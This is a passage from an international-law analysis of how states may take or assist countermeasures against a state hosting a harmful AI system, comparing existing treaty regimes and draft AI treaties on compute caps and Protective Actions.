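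Opponents fear that collective countermeasures would spread disputes. Just Security replies that the usual limits would apply, so the measures would be stabilizing if states followed the law. But states take countermeasures before any court has found a breach. If V has blamed the wrong government, F's involvement turns one mistaken operation into a confrontation between H and a much stronger state. Jackson and Paddeu worry that great powers would use a smaller state's injury as a pretext to attack each other's systems, in a milder version of the proxy wars of the 1970s and 1980s.

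On balance, the objections justify requiring V to make the final decision and carry out the operation itself, but not denying it outside expertise. Existing law can probably accommodate such help.

### Who is responsible for which kind of help

Jackson and Paddeu show that the answer depends on what F does. The table assumes that V's countermeasure is lawful and that F has no right to take one itself.

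| What F does | Whose act it is | F's position toward H |
|---|---|---|
| Gives V intelligence | The countermeasure is V's, and F answers only for its own help | Probably lawful, unless sharing breaks a promise to H |
| Lends V a tool | The same | Probably lawful, unless supplying it breaks a promise to H |
| Places a cyber unit under V's exclusive control | V's alone | No responsibility for what the unit does |
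| Runs the operation together with V | Both states' | Unlawful |
| Acts as V's agent | F's | Unlawful |
| Acts alone, in coordination with V | F's | Unlawful |

Supplying intelligence and tools falls under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act. The help must be clearly linked to that act, and the act must also be wrongful if the helper committed it. On the natural reading of the text, if V's countermeasure is valid, F is not assisting a wrongful act.

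Jackson and Paddeu hesitate to accept it fully. They point out that many governments think the law tolerates countermeasures but does not encourage them, and that the right belongs to V because V was the one injured. To show why such a right might not extend to helpers, they use an example from the criminal law theorist Douglas Husak, in which a mother diverts a train to save her daughter and it kills two other children. The law might forgive the mother because of her bond with her child, but it would hardly encourage a stranger to help her.

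The example fits V's case poorly because the children on the other track had done nothing wrong, while a countermeasure is lawful only against a state that has acted wrongfully. V is more like someone resisting an attacker, whom Husak thinks a bystander may help. Canada's position also assumes that assistance is lawful. States have not confirmed this in practice, but F would have the stronger argument.

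The position is different if F lends people to V. Under Article 6, when one state places an organ at another's disposal, the organ's conduct counts only as the conduct of the receiving state. For example, when the Privy Council in London decides an appeal from Jamaica, it acts for Jamaica and not for the United Kingdom. F's cyber unit could work for V on the same basis, but it would have to exercise V's governmental authority and take orders only from V. States rarely give up that much control over military personnel, and Article 6 would not apply if F kept the power to veto targets. Jackson and Paddeu also doubt that, in a real confrontation, H would accept that a powerful state's hackers had nothing to do with that state.

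The line between assistance and a joint operation is hard to draw. Jackson and Paddeu propose that an operation belongs to both states at least where each makes an essential contribution as part of a common plan. F would only be assisting V if it gave V a general scanning program. If F wrote malware to target H's data center, gained access to it and controlled the malware while V gave final approval, both states would be carrying out the operation. V could still rely on its right to take countermeasures, but F would have no legal excuse for its part.

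AI agents make this line harder to draw. F might lend V an agent that can find and exploit a weakness in H's network with little further instruction. If V's officials choose the target, give the order and can stop the agent, the operation looks like V's. If the agent runs on F's servers and F's staff supervise it, F is helping to carry out the operation as well as supplying the tool.

Calling F an agent of V would not help either. Angelo Sereni, who wrote a study of agency between states in 1940, thought that other states had to be notified of such an arrangement and could then decide whether to recognize it. H would not recognize an arrangement to disable its data center. There is also no general rule allowing V to transfer its excuse to F. Jackson and Paddeu draw a comparison with contract law. If a builder breaks a contract with a customer, the customer may be entitled to withhold payment,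 but cannot authorize a neighbor to stop paying the same builder for a separate job.

In the simplest case, each state acts alone. Even if F and V close their airspace to H's airlines on the same day under a common plan, each needs its own excuse for breaching its aviation treaty with H, and only V has one.

### How F could help V against H

In the earlier case, emergency departments across V are closed and H's regulator has ignored the attack for two days. V has made its demand and may now interrupt the AI system, but none of its engineers can do it, so V asks F for help.

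F should first check whether it is also an injured state. If the system has damaged F's networks too and H has breached its duty toward F, F can take countermeasures in its own right. It could then use any of the forms in the table, including a joint operation, subject to the usual conditions.

If F has suffered no injury, it can start by helping V within V's territory. With V's consent, F's engineers can clean the hospital networks, restore records from backups and block the incoming traffic. This breaches none of H's rights, so F needs no excuse for it.

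F can also tell V which machines run the system and how to reach them, but it has to consider how it got that information. If H disclosed the weakness under a defense treaty that forbids passing it on, F breaches the treaty by telling V, even if V never uses the information. If F broke into H's network to find the machines, that intrusion may be unlawful, because V's right to take countermeasures does not excuse F's spying.

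F is probably also allowed to give V software that interrupts the system for a limited time. V's officials should decide whether to use it, select the machines and give the order. A written request and a record of who made each decision would help F show later that it had only assisted. F's help does not give V any more rights, even if the software could do far more than a lawful countermeasure allows.

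F should not let its own operators shut the system down from F's capital, even if V urgently asks. Under present law, F would itself be committing a breach, and H could take countermeasures against it. Costa Rica would probably defend F's action, Estonia might, and France and Canada would not.

The difference matters even more if V has misjudged H. V is responsible even for an honest mistake, but under Article 16 an assisting state is responsible only if it knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful. If F sincerely believed V's evidence, it would probably not be responsible for supplying the intelligence or the tool, while V would have to repair the damage. F would lose that protection if it knew the evidence was false. If F had carried out the operation itself, its good faith would not excuse it.

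This leaves V with most of the legal risk for an operation it may understand less well than F does. Before using F's software, V should ask to see the evidence against H and test the software on its own machines. It could also ask F to promise in advance to share the cost of compensating H. Such a promise would bind only V and F, so H could still claim the full amount from V.

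## How a future AI treaty could replace general countermeasures

F and V can agree on who pays for a mistake, but their agreement does not bind H. States can also agree in advance how to respond when one of them breaks a rule. If H, V and F had all joined an AI treaty, its terms could settle where V complains, how long V waits and what V may do to H. Those terms could then replace the general rules on countermeasures among the three states.

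### When a special rule displaces the general one

Under Article 55 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the general rules do not apply where special rules govern whether a state has committed a breach or what the consequences are. This is the principle of lex specialis, which a study group of the International Law Commission described as giving priority to the more specific of two rules on the same subject.

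Under the Commission's commentary on Article 55, an AI treaty would displace the general rules on countermeasures only if it actually conflicted with them or showed a discernible intention to exclude them, not merely because it covered the same subject. A treaty that only capped training runs would leave V's right to countermeasures intact. The tribunal in the Archer Daniels Midland case reasoned this way in 2007. The investment chapter of the North American Free Trade Agreement neither provided for nor prohibited countermeasures, so the tribunal judged Mexico's defense under customary law. Simma and Pulkowski, in *Of Planets and the Universe*, likewise conclude that the general rules still apply to whatever a special regime leaves open.

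Even when a treaty leaves countermeasures available, Article 50(2) requires V to follow any dispute procedure that binds V and H and covers their dispute. V cannot suspend that procedure as a countermeasure. The International Court of Justice explained why in 1972, after India had barred Pakistani aircraft from flying over its territory and argued that the relevant aviation treaties were no longer in force between the two states. One purpose of a disputes clause may be to test whether a state was entitled to suspend the treaty, so the clause must still apply after the suspension. V may still take countermeasures while the case is under way, unless the procedure requires it to wait.

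### How existing regimes limit self-help

States have less need of self-help when someone else can enforce their rights. According to a speaker in a later debate at the International Law Commission, an early draft of the Articles was based on the assumption that countermeasures would become unnecessary once a compulsory settlement procedure was under way. European Union members fully accept this principle among themselves and leave breaches of EU law to the EU's institutions and courts. Worldwide treaties vary much more in how far they replace countermeasures.

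The WTO comes closest to the EU model. Under Article 23 of its rules on disputes, a member may not decide for itself that another has broken WTO law. It has to win a ruling, give the loser time to comply, and then ask the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, for permission to retaliate. Permission is almost automatic, because the body can refuse only by a consensus that includes the member asking. But a state that loses can block the process by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members, as the United States did after the 2022 rulings on its steel tariffs. In 2021 the European Union gave itself the power to retaliate without permission against a state that blocks a ruling this way and won't agree to arbitration instead.

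Diplomatic law rules out countermeasures against diplomats and embassies. Iran argued that the 1979 hostage-taking had to be judged in light of decades of American interference in its affairs. The International Court of Justice answered that, even if Iran could prove this, diplomatic law already allowed it to expel diplomats it suspected of spying or to break off relations. The Court called these rules "a self-contained regime". They work partly because a government can expel a diplomat at once, without anyone's permission.

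The Chemical Weapons Convention is more permissive. Its parties promise never to make chemical weapons "under any circumstances", so V could not answer a weapons program in H with one of its own, but it could still freeze H's assets. A party that suspects another of a violation can demand an inspection at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. After a violation, the conference of all parties can suspend a state's rights under the convention and recommend collective measures. In 2021 it suspended Syria's voting rights for using chemical weapons, which was a light penalty.

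Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board reports violations to the Security Council. The Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel, which has never joined the treaty, began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

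The table shows what V could do if an AI treaty copied each regime.

| Model | Self-help left to an injured party | V's position under an AI treaty of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| WTO | Only retaliation that the members have authorized | V waits for a ruling, probably for months or years |
| Diplomatic law | Only the remedies in the treaties | V uses those remedies at once, for instance by cutting off H's supply of chips |
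| Chemical Weapons Convention | Countermeasures that do not involve chemical weapons | V takes ordinary countermeasures but may not start a forbidden training run |
| Nuclear safeguards | Ordinary countermeasures | V takes ordinary countermeasures, and the Security Council may add sanctions |

### The airspace closures against Qatar

Many treaties send disputes to their own body without mentioning countermeasures, which leaves unclear whether that body can hear a case in which one side defends its conduct as a countermeasure. This question arose after Saudi Arabia and three other states closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft in June 2017.

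As the International Court of Justice (2020) recounts, the four states accused Qatar of breaking the Riyadh Agreements, regional accords from 2013 and 2014. In October 2017, Qatar complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which decides disputes about the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. The four replied that the real dispute was about terrorism and interference in their affairs, which an aviation body had no power to judge. The Council rejected this objection in June 2018 by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. According to Papić's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (2021), it gave no reasons.

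The four states appealed and lost. In two nearly identical judgments on July 14, 2020, the Court held that the Council could hear Qatar's complaint because it concerned the aviation treaties. A countermeasure is a defense, and a state cannot take a case away from a body by choosing a particular defense, since the accused could then always decide whether it could be judged. The Council could also examine matters outside aviation, but only to settle the aviation dispute. Qatar had to make a genuine attempt to negotiate first, and the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020) explains that Qatar's approaches within ICAO were enough.

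The same reasoning would apply to an AI treaty with a disputes body. If H complained that V had sabotaged a data center the treaty allowed, V could not end the case by pointing to the attack on its hospitals. The body could investigate the attack to decide whether it excused the sabotage.

A treaty body might not be good at settling disputes over countermeasures. The members of the ICAO Council represent governments, and the Court declined to call it a judicial institution. The Council was also slow to handle Qatar's complaint against the four states that had closed their airspace. ICAO's *Settlement of differences* records that the parties were still exchanging written arguments in October 2020, when the Council postponed the case to its next session. In January 2021, more than three years after Qatar filed its complaint, the four states agreed to reopen their airspace as part of a political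 settlement. The Council had still not decided whether the closures were lawful.

### Protective Actions in the 2025 draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary that deals with delay by letting states act first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a computation. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need advance approval, and any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a monitored facility.

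Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its initial members. The Council acts by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. Under Article XI, a party can complain about another, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

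Article XII defines those actions, and any party may take them without waiting for the Council's recommendation. The table compares them with countermeasures.

| Question | Countermeasures under general law | Protective Actions under Article XII |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers them? | A breach that has already happened | Credible evidence that a state or other actor is working toward superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or imminently intends to |
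| Who decides? | The injured state, at its own risk | Any party, with a review by the Council |
| What comes first? | A demand, then notice and an offer to negotiate unless the matter is urgent | Sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies |
| Is force allowed? | No | Yes, including military action to destroy AI hardware |
| Must the effects be reversible? | As far as possible | No |
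| When must they end? | When the target has complied and made reparation | When the threat is gone |

Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. A company that trained a model slightly over the limit for medical research could therefore expose its host state to a Protective Action, although the action would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

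The requirement of "credible evidence" may also protect a state that makes a mistake. General law does not excuse an honest mistake about H, but V could argue under Article XII that its evidence was credible when it acted and that H had accepted this standard by joining the treaty.

H's acceptance could count as consent to cyber sabotage or the seizure of chips. Military force is harder to justify. The Commission writes in its commentary that states cannot agree to consequences that would violate peremptory norms, and the UN Charter prevails over other treaties. The best precedent for consent in advance is the founding treaty of the African Union, which lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But that treaty requires a decision by the members' Assembly, while Article XII leaves the decision to a single government.

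The draft also relies on self-defense, which it says may require "pre-emptive actions". A group of states cannot widen the Charter's self-defense exception for everyone by writing their own interpretation into a treaty. Article XII therefore cannot by itself make a missile strike on a training run lawful.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments that understood the danger would act regardless of what a treaty said, so it is better to include the threat in the treaty, where it can deter, and set limits on it. Some of those limits are sensible, though they only help if someone can enforce them. A state has to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use a Protective Action to take territory or change a regime.

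### When a council member is the violator

Suppose the United States is the host state and China suspects a forbidden training run there. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a surprise inspection requires the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States can block it, as well as any finding that it broke the treaty. The draft models its inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses that convention's voting rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. It also lacks the Chicago Convention's rule that a council member cannot vote in its own case.

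China could still take a Protective Action, because Article XII does not require approval. If the United States complained, China could also veto a finding that the action was excessive. Each could act against the other on its own evidence, and the Council could hold neither to account. China's main restraint would be fear of American retaliation, which it already has without a treaty.

A smaller state would be in a worse position. If V suspected a run in a country that the United States wanted to protect, it could get neither an inspection nor a finding, and it might lack the means to act alone.

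On a council of two, barring the accused from voting would let the accuser decide alone. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran suggests another way to prevent a veto from blocking measures. UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto by a friendly state could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025. An AI treaty could similarly allow certain non-forcible measures, such as a halt to chip sales, unless the whole council agreed to stop them.

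No government backs the proposal. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still concede in the July 2026 version that the political will is missing.

### The 2023 draft

An earlier proposal leaves much more to general law. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also sets the ban at 10^24 FLOP and requires safeguards above 10^21. Parties would report suspected violations to the Security Council and negotiate in good faith to create an enforcement agency. If a dispute arose, they would consult each other and try to settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

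This draft does not exclude countermeasures, so V would keep its ordinary right to take them, but V would gain no new right to use force. The reports to the Security Council would be of little use against the United States or China, because both have a veto there.

Miotti's most useful provision for V may be the duty of each party to develop plans for halting a dangerous training run or withdrawing a model from use, and to test those plans regularly. If H never held a test, it would be in breach before any AI system had harmed anyone, and V could take a modest countermeasure, such as suspending a payment, until H held one. General law gives V no equally clear basis for countermeasures before harm occurs.

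### If H is a party and exceeds the limit

Suppose H and V have both joined a treaty on the terms Scher and colleagues propose, and a company in H trains a model with three times the permitted computation. V has a much easier case than it had over its hospitals, because H promised to prevent such runs and V does not have to show that H directed the company. H might answer that it did not "permit" the run, the word used in Article IV, because it did not know about it. But Article I also requires H to "prevent" such runs. V probably also counts as an injured state, as it would after a breach of a disarmament treaty.

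The difficulty is time, because 20,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed would reach the limit in about 28 hours, and H has 36 hours just to acknowledge V's complaint. H then has until the end of the fifth day to give an explanation, by which time the same chips could have performed more than four times the permitted computation. An inspection would come later still, since H has another 24 hours to admit the inspectors once the Council has approved it.

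The draft has no equivalent of the WTO's ban on unilateral findings, so V could make its complaint and take an ordinary countermeasure while the procedure ran. Blocking the data center's traffic might interrupt the run if the company was controlling it from elsewhere, and freezing H's assets would pressure its government. V could not respond with an oversized training run of its own, because it owes compliance with the training limit to F and every other party as well as to H, and those other parties have done nothing wrong.

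V would have good reason to call whatever it did a Protective Action, because Article XII bars parties from answering a "measured" Protective Action with reprisals or sanctions. H would therefore give up countermeasures that general law might otherwise allow it. The draft displaces the general rules most clearly here, and this benefits the state that acts first. H could complain to the Executive Council that V had gone too far, but it would need both the United States and China to agree.

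The treaty would not cover every dispute between H and V. If the finished model then attacked V's hospitals and H ignored V's warnings, H would also breach its duty of due diligence. V could take countermeasures for that breach under the general rules, because a cap on training does not conflict with them.

### If H is not a party

A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted them. If H never joined, it can train a model of any size without breaking the limit, so V and its partners have no breach to justify a countermeasure. They can still refuse to sell H chips or computing time unless another agreement forbids the refusal, and the draft requires its parties to deny non-parties access to both.

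It also authorizes Protective Actions against non-parties, but that does not change H's rights. H can still invoke the ban on force and, on the stricter view of sovereignty, the rule against intrusions into its computers. The parties can promise each other not to treat a strike on H as aggression, but that promise binds neither H nor the Security Council. Unlawful sabotage by V would also entitle H to take countermeasures of its own.

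Article I of the draft could then draw other parties into the dispute. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that they do not have to enforce the ban against outsiders themselves, but must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by those that do. If F gave V intelligence for an unlawful strike, knowing what it was for, F would share responsibility toward H for helping. F could avoid this by standing aside, or by arguing that an unlawful measure is not "reasonable". But if F had a defense treaty with H, standing aside could breach that treaty.

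To leave the treaty, H would have to give 12 months' notice and remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable, and it would remain open to Protective Actions afterward. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent, because the Security Council imposed them in 2006, after the country had withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Council acted under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea. An AI coalition would have no such authority over a former member unless that state's earlier consent survived its departure, and consent to a future military strike is the part least likely to survive.

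A government can accept obligations without joining the treaty. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but allows nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. If H made such a commitment to V and broke it, V would have the breach that a countermeasure requires.

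### When the treaty's own procedure fails

Suppose instead that the treaty does rule out countermeasures between its parties, as WTO law does for trade, but the procedure it offers V does not work. The Commission's study group concluded in 2006 that general law applies again when a special regime has failed, meaning the regime has no reasonable prospect of achieving its purpose. V would have a good argument that the regime had failed if H sat on the council and vetoed every complaint against itself, but a poor one if inspectors were due in a week and V thought that was too long. H would dispute the argument, and V would again be acting at its own risk.

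If the treaty's procedure worked but was slow, V would have to use other options. It could suspend the treaty for a material breach, but this would mainly release V from its own obligations under the treaty and would not stop the system in H. It could plead necessity if its hospitals were failing, unless the treaty excluded that plea as well. It could also ask the Security Council to act.

Drafters could spare V this search by allowing temporary measures. For example, the treaty might let a party block traffic from a suspect data center for 72 hours, provided the party told the host state and the council at once and damaged nothing. A small panel of independent experts could then extend or end the block, and order compensation if the suspicion proved wrong. V could lawfully protect its hospitals in the first hours while leaving H's data center intact.
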